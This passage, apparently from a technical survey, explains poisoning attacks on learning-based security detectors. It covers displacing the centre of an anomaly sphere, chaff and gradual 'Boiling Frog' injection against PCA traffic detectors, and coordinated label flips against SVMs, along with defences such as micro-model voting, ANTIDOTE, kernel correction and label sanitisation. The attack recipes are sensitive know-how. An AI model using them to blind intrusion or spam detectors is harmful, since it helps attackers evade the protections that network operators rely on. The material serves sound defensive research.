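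The oldest-out rule is somewhat worse for the defender than average-out, although they treat it as essentially equivalent too because the attacker's moves do not affect which point is removed next. The oldest points are honest ones from around the original centre. Once the attack is under way, they lie behind the current centre and hold it back, so discarding them first helps the attacker. Over one full window of attack points, the update rule gives an average displacement of about 1.72 radii, compared with 1 for average-out.

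Nearest-out looks more promising. If an attacker keeps sending similar points, each new one should mostly replace one of the attacker's earlier points, while honest points elsewhere stay in the window. The attacker also faces a harder problem, because the position of a new point determines which stored point it replaces.

Kloft and Laskov find the attacker's best point by dividing the sphere into cells, one for each stored point, containing all the positions closer to that point than to any other. If the new point x lands in the cell of xⱼ, the detector discards xⱼ and the centre moves by (x − xⱼ)/n. The attacker finds the position in each cell that moves the centre furthest towards the target A, then sends the best of these n candidates. Standard optimisation software can do this quickly. As the sphere moves, a whole cell may end up outside it. The attacker could then never replace that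 cell's point, which would permanently hold the centre back, so the attacker has to replace it before this happens.

They simulated the attack on a window of 100 points drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with the radius set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The attacker sent 500 points in a randomly chosen direction. They tried between 2 and 100 dimensions and averaged ten runs for each. The displacement grew linearly in every case, and faster in higher dimensions. In low dimensions the centre moved about as far as that of a detector that keeps every point, while in high dimensions it moved further than with average-out.

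A rough geometrical argument explains why dimension matters. If n cells of equal size fill a sphere of radius r in d dimensions, each has a radius of about r·n^(−1/d). For 100 points, this radius is 0.1r in two dimensions, so a new point must lie close to the one it replaces and changes the average very little. In 100 dimensions it is about 0.95r, so even the nearest stored point is far away. The attack in the simulation maximises only the next step, and nobody has shown that it is best over a whole sequence, so nearest-out may be weaker than these results suggest.

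### When honest traffic pulls the centre back

The analysis so far assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data. Normally, honest points also keep arriving and pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov modelled this for the average-out rule. In their model, each new point independently comes from the attacker with probability ν, the poison fraction. The honest points come from a fixed distribution that lies within the original sphere and has its mean at the original centre. The model also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, even one outside the sphere's current position.

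The attacker's best point is still on the edge of the sphere, and it moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. An honest point lies at the original centre on average, so it moves the centre back by Dᵢ/n. Taking expectations,

E(Dᵢ₊₁) = E(Dᵢ) + ν/n − (1 − ν)·E(Dᵢ)/n

The further the centre has moved, the harder the honest points pull it back. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)·E(D), which gives

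E(D) = ν/(1 − ν)

Starting from zero, the expected displacement approaches this limit but never exceeds it. Solving the recursion gives the whole curve, where i now counts all arriving points and not just the attacker's:

E(Dᵢ) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ] · ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5 per cent of the data can move the centre by about 0.053 radii on average, and one who supplies 20 per cent can move it by 0.25 radii. Moving it by three radii takes 75 per cent. If the target is beyond the limit for the attacker's share, sending poison for longer doesn't help. With ν = 5 per cent and n = 1,000, the centre covers 95 per cent of the distance to the limit after about 3,150 points, of which about 160 are the attacker's. The window size affects how quickly the centre approaches the limit, but not the limit itself.

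However, this limit applies to the average displacement, and the centre also fluctuates as random honest points come and go. In the same example, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the average displacement. An attacker could therefore sometimes get a target accepted even if the average displacement is slightly too small. Larger windows reduce this risk. In a simulation with 5 per cent poison and a window of 100,000 points, the measured displacement closely followed the predicted curve over 500,000 steps.

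### Tests on web traffic

To see how far real attacks lie from normal data, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web traffic at the Fraunhofer institute FIRST in Berlin. They drew a random sample of 2,950 from the 145,069 requests, which averaged 489 bytes. For the attacks, they used 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They described each request by its three-byte sequences, which gave about 16.8 million possible features, and normalised the results so that the length of a request would not matter. Without poisoning, the detector scored 0.987, where 1 is perfect, on a measure of how accurately it separated attacks from normal requests at false-alarm rates below 1 per cent.

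A crafted point has to correspond to a request that someone could send. Finding the string of bytes that best matches a chosen set of features is intractable in general, so the attack joins copies of real requests in suitable proportions. The results can be conspicuously long. The attacker can put the joined text in a part of the request that the server ignores, such as the body of a request that doesn't need one.

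In the first experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data to a nearest-out detector with a window of 250 requests. For each exploit, the attack continued until the detector accepted the exploit. This took roughly 5 to 88 requests, or between 2 and 35 per cent of the window size. The centre moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts. Kloft and Laskov attribute the difference to the approximations needed to build real requests.

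The attacks needed so few requests because the exploits were only just outside the sphere. With a training set of 1,000 requests, they lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii from its edge. Over such short distances, logarithmic and linear growth in the centre's displacement differ little. For the furthest exploit, the attacker would have needed about 197 points against a detector that kept every past point, compared with 179 against average-out. The exponential growth in required points shown in the 2006 result would therefore have given almost no protection against these attacks.

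The limit on displacement was more useful. Solving D = ν/(1 − ν) for ν gives the smallest share of traffic that an attacker needs:

ν = D/(1 + D)

For the 20 exploits, this critical share ranged from 5.5 to 15.2 per cent, and for 15 of them it was above 13 per cent. Kloft and Laskov then simulated poisoning attacks for the two extreme cases, using average-out:

| Exploit | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
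|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The theory therefore predicted the outcome well, at least for these two exploits and honest traffic drawn repeatedly from a fixed sample.

Kloft and Laskov suggest that generating so much traffic could be prohibitively expensive on highly visible sites, but it would be easy on a smaller site. The Fraunhofer server received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker could supply 5.5 per cent of the traffic with about 840 extra requests a day, or roughly one every 100 seconds, and 15.2 per cent with about 2,600. The attacker could also choose a quiet time. At that server's average rate, 1,000 requests arrive in less than two hours, so an attacker who supplied a large share of the traffic for part of one night could move the centre a long way while supplying only a small share over the whole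 day.

### Halting the updates when false alarms rise

The limit of ν/(1 − ν) holds only if the detector accepts every honest point, which a real one would not do. As the centre moves towards the target, honest points on the far side fall outside the sphere. The detector stops training on them, so they no longer pull the centre back. The centre then moves faster, and more honest points fall outside the sphere.

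Kloft and Laskov's safeguard is to monitor the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of honest points that the detector rejects, and to stop learning if it exceeds a threshold α. In the version described in Kloft and Laskov's technical report, the detector also goes back to an earlier state known to be safe. They prove that the expected displacement then stays below

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

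The proof no longer assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, but it does require the honest data to be symmetrical about the original centre along the direction of attack, so that returning to the safe state does not help the attacker. When the threshold α is 0, the formula reduces to ν/(1 − ν). For an attacker with 5 per cent of the traffic, a threshold of 0.5 per cent raises the bound slightly, from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, while a threshold of 5 per cent roughly doubles it, to 0.108. No threshold, however strict, brings the bound below ν/(1 − ν), so the safeguard offers no guarantee against an attacker whose share of the traffic is already large enough.

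If the threshold is too low, ordinary fluctuations will keep switching off the updates. To choose a threshold, Kloft and Laskov ran poisoning attacks that made up different shares of the traffic, with the WebDAV exploit as the target. They measured the false-alarm rate on 500 held-out honest requests and recorded its maximum over 10,000 steps and ten runs. They concluded that 0.5 per cent was a reasonable threshold. This is only two or three of the 500 requests, so the measurement was coarse.

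A real site could measure the false-alarm rate more precisely because it sees more traffic. At 14,500 requests a day, the normal rate of 0.1 per cent means about 15 false alarms, while 0.5 per cent means about 73. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data until there is enough for a reliable estimate, perhaps for 24 hours, and only then training on it. The detector would then no longer be learning strictly online, and it would take at least a day to respond to any change.

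Someone also has to determine which alarms are false. In the experiment, every held-back request was known to be honest, so any alarm they raised was false. Once the detector is in operation, its alarms include real attacks, so staff would have to check them or test the detector on clean reference data, which go out of date.

Concept drift causes false alarms as well. If a site launches a new service and the detector starts rejecting requests to it, the safeguard will stop the detector from learning about the service. The proofs assume that honest data always come from the same distribution, so they give no guarantee when the traffic changes.

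## Intrusion detectors retrained on live traffic: voting models and robust statistics

Operators train intrusion detectors on traffic recorded from the network they want to protect. This traffic usually contains some attacks, and nobody has time to search millions of packets for them. An anomaly detector that trains on an attack may then accept it as normal. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues proposed training many small detectors on different periods and letting them vote on which traffic to keep. A year later, Benjamin Rubinstein, Nelson and their colleagues published ANTIDOTE, a detector whose statistics change little when a minority of measurements are extreme. Both defences are for detectors that retrain at intervals.

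### Small models that vote

Cretu and colleagues' method works with any anomaly detector, because it changes only the data that the detector trains on:

1. Cut the recorded traffic into slices of a few hours and train a separate copy of the detector, called a micro-model, on each slice.
2. Test every packet in a second recording, or in the same one, against all the micro-models. Let L(j,i) be 1 if micro-model i flags packet j, and 0 otherwise.
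3. Give each packet the score Σᵢ wᵢL(j,i) / Σᵢ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of micro-model i.
4. Train the final detector on the packets that score no more than a threshold V. Use the others to train a second model, of abnormal traffic.

The method relies on attacks being short. A worm that is active for one day appears in about nine three-hour slices. The nine micro-models trained on those slices may accept its packets, but if there are 100 slices, the other 91 still flag them. With equal weights, the packets score 0.91 and the defence removes them.

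With V = 0.35, an attack enters the final training set only if at least 65 of the 100 micro-models classify it as normal. The same rule also removes legitimate requests that most micro-models classify as abnormal. Cretu and colleagues intended it to remove material such as the random parts of web cookies, which carry no information about a site's normal behaviour.

They also tried weighting each micro-model by the number of packets in its slice, which worked slightly better. However, an attacker can then increase the weight of a poisoned slice by sending more traffic during it.

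### Results on 500 hours of traffic

Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic at three servers, www1, www and lists. They used 300 hours to build the micro-models, 100 to train the final detector and 100 to test it. The traffic already contained real attacks on phpBB, which is web forum software. Nobody knew what fraction of the training data was poisoned. The test data contained 99 known attack packets among about 775,000 for www1, 70 among 656,000 for www and 81 among 26,000 for lists.

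They tested two detectors. Anagram learns which short sequences of bytes occur in normal packets, and Payl learns how often each byte value occurs in packets of a given length.

| Detector and server | Attacks detected: unfiltered training | Attacks detected: after voting | False alarms: unfiltered training | False alarms: after voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
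| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.8% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64.2% | 86.5% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Without the vote, Anagram missed every attack because it had already learned them as normal. Making it more sensitive would only have added false alarms. With known attack signatures from the intrusion detector Snort, it still caught only 17 to 20 per cent of the attacks.

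In most cases, the improvement came with more false alarms. On www, Anagram's false alarms rose from about 66 to about 2,200 in 100 hours. Payl's on www1 rose from about 6,500 to more than 51,000. But Payl's false alarms on lists fell sharply, mainly because the vote removed packets of one length that had distorted its model.

Cretu and colleagues argued that a machine could check these alarms. Their design sends each flagged packet to a shadow server, an instrumented copy of the real server that shows whether the packet does harm. One instrumentation tool makes a server 44 times slower. If the shadow server handles only the 0.10 per cent of packets that Anagram wrongly flags on www1, the average response time rises by about 4 per cent. Payl wrongly flags 6.64 per cent, which would nearly quadruple the average response time.

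The detection rates are somewhat optimistic because Cretu and colleagues chose the value of V that gave the best detection. In another test, they injected four other attacks into the traffic, including the Code Red worm, and both detectors recognised all four after voting.

### Poison in every slice

Cretu and colleagues then tried the attack that their assumption rules out. They put one of the forum attacks into every slice and into the recording used to train the final detector. With V at 0.35, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to 29 per cent on www1, 38 per cent on www and 36 per cent on lists. The false alarm rate did not rise, so the operator would have had no warning from it.

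Such an attack needs persistence more than volume. If one copy per slice is enough, the attacker needs to send only eight packets a day. A worm outbreak that makes up most of one day's traffic is much easier to remove.

For the poisoning to work, the copies have to resemble one another. In another experiment, Cretu and colleagues used CLET, a program that rewrites malicious code so that each copy looks different. They put 20 samples in each of 100 slices and another 100 in the second recording. Every micro-model still flagged all the samples in the second recording, because on average 82 per cent of their byte sequences were unfamiliar.

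To counter long-lasting attacks, they proposed that sites share their models of abnormal traffic. An attack that has poisoned one site may have been brief or absent elsewhere, so another site's vote may have caught it. The poisoned site can then delete from its model of normal traffic every byte sequence that also appears in the other sites' models of abnormal traffic. In tests with one poisoned server and two clean ones, this restored detection to 100 per cent on all three servers, up from about 45–52 per cent. It took less than half a minute, but it roughly doubled or tripled the false alarms, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be normal at another.

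The alternative is to test the site's training packets against the other sites' models, remove the matches and retrain. That also restored detection to 100 per cent and kept false alarms between 0.10 and 0.26 per cent, but took 11 to 33 minutes. Both versions fail if an attacker poisons all the sites at once, and a dishonest participant could use the shared models to make others delete legitimate traffic.

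### Replacing old slices with new ones

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, 2009) sets the method's parameters automatically and keeps the models up to date. Its system ends a slice when new byte sequences have become rare, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on average. To choose the threshold V, the system looks at packets that some micro-models flag and others do not. It calculates p(V), the share of these packets that V would keep, and picks the V that maximises p(V) − V. This gave a threshold of 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists. Compared with the best settings found by hand, detection on www1 fell from 100 to 92.9 per cent and false alarms rose from 0.10 to 0.16 per cent, while the results for lists were unchanged.

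To follow concept drift, the system keeps the 25 most recent micro-models, which cover about 75 hours. Each new one replaces the oldest, and the system repeats the vote and rebuilds the final detector. An update took just over six minutes on a four-core machine. Over the original 500 hours, updating made little difference to the alert rate, because the traffic hardly changed. When Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues switched to www1 traffic recorded months apart, a detector that never updated kept raising alerts on about 7 per cent of it. The updating detector's rate also jumped at first but then fell below 1 per cent.

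Updating also makes poisoning quicker. With V = 0.35 and equal weights, an attack has to poison 17 of the 25 micro-models, which takes about two days if each slice lasts three hours. Poisoning 65 of the original 100 would take more than eight days. As in the moving-centre detector, a shorter window makes poisoning faster. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot distinguish a legitimate change from an attack that slowly pollutes most of the micro-models.

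### Principal component analysis of network traffic

The Berkeley group studied slow poisoning on a backbone network detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had published in 2004. The detector looks for unusual volumes of traffic, such as those caused by a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with data. The operator can easily measure the total traffic on each link, but not the traffic in each flow, which runs from one entry point to one exit point. Since a flow adds traffic to every link on its route, the detector looks for unusual combinations of link volumes.

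Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. Each measurement, x, is a list of link volumes, treated as a point in space. PCA subtracts the average, c, and finds the direction with the greatest variance, then the direction at right angles to it with the greatest remaining variance, and so on. On Abilene, a research network in the United States, four components captured most of the variation because traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together.

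The detector splits x − c into a part that these four components can reproduce and a remainder, r. It raises an alarm if

‖r‖² > Q

where Q is a threshold based on the assumption that the remainders follow a normal distribution. A sudden flood along one flow usually breaks the normal pattern and leaves a large remainder.

An attacker can prepare for such a flood by sending extra traffic, called chaff, along the same flow while the detector collects training data. The chaff has to vary, because PCA follows variance and ignores a constant addition. Suppose normal traffic has a variance of 9 in one direction and 1 in a second, unrelated direction, and the detector keeps one component. That component lies along the first direction, so a flood of size 10 in the second has a squared remainder of about 100. If chaff raises the variance in the second direction to 16, the component switches to that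 direction and the same flood leaves almost no remainder. In a real network the components usually tilt only part of the way, but this can be enough to keep a flood below the threshold.

### Raising the poison a little each week

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) used data from Abilene's 12 access points. Each set of 54 link measurements covered five minutes, giving 2,016 sets a week. The detector trained on one week's traffic and was attacked in the next. The attacker controlled one access point and could add traffic there but not delay or remove anyone else's.

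The stronger of the two realistic attacks, Add-More-If-Bigger, observes the current traffic x on the link where the flow enters the network. It adds

a = (max{0, x − α})^θ

where α is typically the average traffic and θ controls the strength of the attack. Adding chaff when traffic is already high increases the variance more than adding the same amount at random times.

On clean data the detector missed about 4 per cent of floods. Increasing traffic on the links along the poisoned flow by an average of 4 per cent doubled the miss rate, and an increase of 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. A later account by Huang and colleagues gives a miss rate of 28 per cent for the same 10 per cent increase. The increases measure the volume of added traffic, not the share of training examples that the attacker controls. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that keeping more than four components did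 not protect the detector.

An attacker can poison a detector gradually over several retrainings. This attack, called Boiling Frog, targets an operator who retrains the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the current detector flags. The attacker starts with a small amount of chaff, most of which the detector accepts. The next detector has trained on that chaff, so it tolerates slightly more, and the attacker increases the amount by a fixed percentage each week. Removing flagged traffic does little good because the detector that flags it is already slightly poisoned. With volume growing 5 per cent a week, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of evading detection after three weeks. Slower growth took many more weeks but was harder to notice.

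### ANTIDOTE's robust components and threshold

ANTIDOTE keeps the basic design of the PCA detector but changes how it measures variation. Variance depends on squared distances from the average, so a few extreme points can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the positions of the measurements along one direction. For the nine integers from −4 to 4, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 2.7 and the MAD is 2. If an attacker changes the two largest values to 30 and 40, the standard deviation rises to about 16.2, but the MAD stays at 2. An attacker has to control at least half of the points to push the MAD arbitrarily far, and no measure of spread can tolerate a larger share.

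According to Nelson's thesis, ANTIDOTE replaces the average c with a spatial median, the point whose total distance to all the measurements is smallest, and then searches for the direction with the largest MAD. There is no efficient exact method for finding this direction, so ANTIDOTE uses PCA-GRID, an approximate search that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-GRID starts from one direction and tries a range of angles between that direction and each coordinate axis in turn. It keeps the best direction so far and repeats the process with smaller angles. After finding a component, it removes that component from the data and searches for the next.

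ANTIDOTE also needed a different alarm threshold. The remainders from the robust components have longer tails than a normal distribution, so the old formula would have set the threshold too low and flagged too much honest traffic. ANTIDOTE instead assumes a Laplace distribution, under which a value more than four standard deviations above the centre is about 55 times as likely as under a normal distribution. For the original PCA components, the two formulas gave nearly the same threshold.

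Nelson compared the detectors on all 144 Abilene flows. With 10 per cent chaff, the original detector's tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms became much worse, and with moderate amounts of chaff the detector approached random guessing. ANTIDOTE's became only slightly worse at 10 per cent. ANTIDOTE also rejected more of the poisoned training data and protected nearly every flow. Without poisoning, the two detectors performed similarly, and Nelson calls ANTIDOTE's loss of accuracy insignificant.

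Some flows are also easier to attack than others. The flows between Chicago and Los Angeles were easy to exploit under ordinary PCA even before poisoning, because the normal components already covered them well. The robust components removed that weakness, but one flow at Washington was moderately exposed under both methods.

These tests probably favour ANTIDOTE. The group designed its poisoning attacks to increase variance, then chose PCA-GRID from several robust methods because it resisted those attacks best. An adaptive attacker would try to increase the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead.

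### Poison confined in time, or to a minority of the data

Voting and robust statistics fail under different conditions. Voting can remove an attack that dominates several slices, as long as most of the other micro-models have not learned to accept it, but an attacker can defeat the vote by placing a few packets in every slice. ANTIDOTE can tolerate a few extreme measurements every day because they have little effect on the median. It is more vulnerable to an attacker who alters most of the 2,016 measurements in a week by moderate, varying amounts, which increases the MAD as well as the variance.

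The limit of one half on the MAD means only that an attacker who poisons less than half of the data cannot make the measured spread arbitrarily large. It does not guarantee that ANTIDOTE will detect floods, because a smaller share of poisoned data can still tilt the components somewhat. The attacks in the tests also affected a large share of the week's measurements. The random attack in the 2008 study added chaff to about half of them, and Add-More-If-Bigger added it whenever traffic was above the chosen level. Add-More-If-Bigger puts the most chaff into the busiest periods, which helps a defence that discounts extremes.

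Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues suggested using information from outside the training data to distinguish slow poisoning from legitimate changes in traffic. They proposed using models from other sites and checking whether the protected server responds to a suspicious request with an error page, but they left the error-page check for future work.

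## Flipped labels and support vector machines

ANTIDOTE and the voting detectors learn from unlabelled traffic, so an attacker can poison them only through the traffic itself. A classifier also needs labels, and an attacker may supply some of them, as spammers did when they voted "not spam" on their own messages. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) gives another example, PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that asks its users to check some of its decisions.

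In their 2011 paper, Biggio and colleagues studied how much an attacker can damage a support vector machine (SVM) by flipping labels alone, and proposed a small change to the training that makes the SVM less sensitive to flips. They used batch training throughout, so the results apply to a filter that trains once, or to a single refit of one that retrains periodically.

### Choosing which labels to flip

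The attacker knows the training data and may flip a fixed number of labels. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the 2011 attack uses a heuristic:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data. Record each point's weight αᵢ and its score sᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ), which is large if the SVM classifies the point correctly and with confidence.
2. Draw a second SVM with random weights, and compute the scores qᵢ that it gives the same points.
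3. Scale both sets of scores so that the largest is 1, and compute vᵢ = αᵢ/C − 0.1sᵢ − 0.1qᵢ for each point.
4. Flip the labels of the points with the lowest vᵢ, retrain the SVM and measure its error.
5. Repeat from step 2 many times, and keep the set of flips that caused the most errors.

The term αᵢ/C is 0 for reserve points, which have no effect on the clean boundary, and 1 for error support vectors. The other two terms count for a tenth as much, so the attacker mostly flips reserve points, starting with those that the clean SVM classifies most confidently. As in the earlier three-point example, the retrained SVM must give weight to a flipped reserve point. Flipping a point that already violates the margin has much less effect.

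The attacker uses the random SVM to coordinate the flips across the two classes. The attacker favours points whose true labels match the random SVM's predictions, so the flipped labels are all the opposite of those predictions. The flips therefore all pull the real boundary towards the random one with its two sides swapped. Most random directions are poor choices, so the attacker tries many.

### Why coordinated flips tilt the boundary

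Suppose the training set has 50 positive points at each of (1, 2) and (1, −2), and 50 negative points at each of (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Suppose also that the SVM has a straight boundary and no offset b, and gives every point the same weight. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that an SVM without an offset gives equal weights if C is small enough. For these points, C = 1/800 is small enough.

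The boundary is then perpendicular to the sum of yᵢxᵢ over all the points, which is (200, 0). It is a vertical line that separates the classes without error. If an attacker flips 10 labels in each group, or 20 per cent of the total, the sum shrinks to (120, 0) and the boundary stays where it was. In general, flipping each label with probability m multiplies the expected sum by 1 − 2m, which changes its length but not its direction.

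Suppose the attacker flips 20 labels at (1, 2) and 20 at (−1, −2). Each flip adds (−2, −4) to the sum, which becomes (120, −160). The boundary turns by 53 degrees, and the SVM now misclassifies every point in those two groups, which is half of the data, even though 30 of the 50 labels in each group are still correct. A total of 21 flips would have been enough to misclassify the same points.

### The kernel correction

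The defence changes the matrix that an SVM uses in training. The SVM chooses its weights by minimising

½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ − Σᵢ αᵢ, where Qᵢⱼ = yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to the limits 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0. The labels enter Q only as products of pairs. Suppose that each label flips independently with probability m. For two different points, the product yᵢyⱼ keeps its sign if neither label flips or both do, which has probability (1 − m)² + m². It changes sign with probability 2m(1 − m). The expected product is therefore the original one multiplied by

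(1 − m)² + m² − 2m(1 − m) = 1 − 4m(1 − m)

Each diagonal entry of Q contains yᵢ², which is 1 whether or not the label flips. The correction therefore multiplies every off-diagonal entry by 1 − 4m(1 − m) and leaves the diagonal unchanged. The factor is 0.81 for m = 0.05, 0.64 for m = 0.1 and 0 for m = 0.5.

To see what this does to the weights, write λ for the factor. The corrected objective is

½λ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ + ½(1 − λ) Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ)αᵢ² − Σᵢ αᵢ

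The new middle term penalises the squares of the weights. If K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is 1 for every point, a weight of 1 on a single point adds 1 to the sum of squares, while the same total spread equally over ten points adds 0.1. The SVM therefore relies on more points and gives them more equal weights, so a single flipped label has less influence. At m = 0.5, the objective no longer includes the relations between different points. If the classes are also the same size, every point gets the same weight.

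Multiplying the off-diagonal entries of Q by λ prepares the SVM for flips in general and works like extra regularisation, the penalty that stops a model from fitting individual points too closely. The correction does not estimate Q as it was before the attack, because flips shrink the expected off-diagonal entries and recovering the clean matrix would require dividing by λ.

### When the correction should help

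Biggio and colleagues called their study a preliminary investigation. In principle, the correction should help most when C is large, because C caps the weight of each point. With a large C, an ordinary SVM can give a flipped point almost as much weight as it takes to fit it, and the new penalty is the main limit on that weight. With a small C, the cap has already evened out the weights, and more smoothing can make the SVM miss real structure in the data. If C is so small that the result of Mohgaonkar and colleagues applies, the correction has no effect, because it only shrinks entries of the matrix. The corrected SVM therefore still meets their condition and gives every point the same weight C.

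The defender also has to choose m, and can't rely on cross-validation to do so. Cross-validation trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, and here both parts contain flipped labels. A setting that fits the attacker's labels may therefore score better than one that resists them. The defender has to guess the share of flipped labels or obtain some labels from a trusted source.

*Infinity-norm support vector machines against adversarial label contamination* describes a later defence that also aims to use more support vectors and balance their contributions. The defence improved security against flipped labels in a test on malware detection. However, the SVM in the four-group example already had equal weights, and 21 coordinated flips out of 200 still defeated it. Equal weights limit the effect of one flip, but the effects of many flips in the same direction still add up.

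### Searching for the worst flips

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, turned the choice of flips into an optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be 1 if the attacker flips label i and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be the cost of that flip. The attacker wants to

maximise the loss on test data of the SVM trained on the flipped labels, subject to Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ ≤ B

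where B is the attacker's budget. Every candidate set of flips requires a new SVM, so the exact problem is intractable even for small training sets. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

Their approximation, ALFA, looks for labels that the clean SVM fits badly but that a retrained SVM would fit well. It allows fractional flips and alternates between two easier problems, fitting the SVM to the current flips and choosing the best flips for the current SVM. This usually takes 5 to 10 rounds, or about three seconds for 300 points.

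They measured how many labels an attacker must flip to make an SVM no better than guessing. These are averages over their ten data sets, with 200 training points each:

| Labels flipped | Straight boundary | Curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary first | 70.8% | 62.9% |
| At random | 41.6% | 26.9% |
| Furthest from the boundary first | 27.5% | 17.2% |
| Chosen by ALFA | 27.3% | 11.0% |

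With a straight boundary, flipping the labels of the furthest points worked about as well as ALFA. ALFA's optimisation worked better against curved boundaries, which a few flipped labels can bend locally. SVMs with curved boundaries became harder to attack as the training set grew. ALFA had to flip 8.0 per cent of the labels with 100 training points and 12.6 per cent with 300. All the training sets were tiny, so these percentages may not apply to a filter trained on millions of messages.

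Xiao and colleagues also adapted ALFA to the corrected SVM of 2011. The SVM resists random label noise but "still greatly suffers from ALFA", as one would expect from a correction that assumes labels are flipped independently.

Biggio and Nelson then joined Xiao and colleagues for the 2015 study, which compares four attacks, including ALFA and a version of the 2011 heuristic that keeps the flips that tilt the decision boundary most. Of the other two, one adjusts the labels gradually, as if they were continuous numbers, and the other builds up groups of flips that do damage together. This time the SVMs had well-chosen settings and 500 training points from each of five data sets. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the four attacks raised the error rate to almost 50 per cent on most of the data sets, while random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly reached 30 per cent. Xiao,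 Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows all the training data and can flip any label as easily as any other, but someone who controls a few user accounts can flip only the labels those accounts supply.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) try to repair the labels before training, whereas the kernel correction leaves them unchanged. Their defence finds each training point's k nearest neighbours. If the most common label among those neighbours has a share of at least η, the defence assigns that label to the point. The idea is that a damaging flip is often far from the boundary, where the surrounding points correctly have the opposite label.

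In the four-group example, each point has 49 others at the same position, and at least 29 of them still have the right label after the 40 coordinated flips. With k = 49, this defence would restore every label.

Paudice and colleagues tested relabelling against a greedy attack. At each step, the attacker tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the classifier after each trial and keeps the flip that does the most harm on a validation set. They attacked a linear classifier with the same loss function as an SVM, trained on 100 points. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels multiplied its error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on images of handwritten ones and sevens, and 4.5 on spam. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its level on clean data for the cancer and spam sets and rose very slightly for the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse.

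The experiment used η = 0.5. With two classes, the more common label among a point's neighbours always has a share of at least half, so this setting relabels every point by its neighbours' vote, regardless of its original label. In effect, the classifier learns to approximate a nearest-neighbour classifier. A higher η changes fewer unflipped labels but also corrects fewer flipped ones.

Choosing k also required 100 validation points that the attacker couldn't alter, as many as there were training points. The vote can also add errors if the attacker concentrates the flips, because when most labels in a small region are false, the defence will flip the correct ones there to match. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated attack points for future research.

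### Training against simulated flips

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, apply it to label flips with a method called FLORAL. In each round, a simulated attacker takes the points with the largest weights in the current SVM and flips the labels of a random half of them. The SVM then takes one gradient step on these labels and adjusts its weights to satisfy the usual constraints, and the next round starts with a new set of flips. If a point keeps a large weight over many rounds, the SVM will therefore have to train with that point's label flipped.

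Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with the earlier defences on Moon, an artificial data set of 2,000 points in two dimensions. The flips were of points far from a straight boundary. They set the parameters of the kernel correction and of neighbour relabelling to match the true share of flipped labels, which a real defender would not know. These are the accuracies at the end of training, in per cent, for C = 10:

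| Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | Kernel correction | Neighbour relabelling | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.8 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| 5% | 95.7 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 96.6 |
| 10% | 90.0 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 90.7 |
| 15% | 82.3 | 82.9 | 82.3 | 91.7 |
| 20% | 77.1 | 75.8 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
| 25% | 71.7 | 69.3 | 72.1 | 76.8 |

The kernel correction beat the ordinary SVM at only one of the six levels, by 0.6 points. Neighbour relabelling matched the ordinary SVM exactly at 15 and 20 per cent, which suggests that it changed hardly any labels at those levels. FLORAL was clearly better from 15 per cent upwards.

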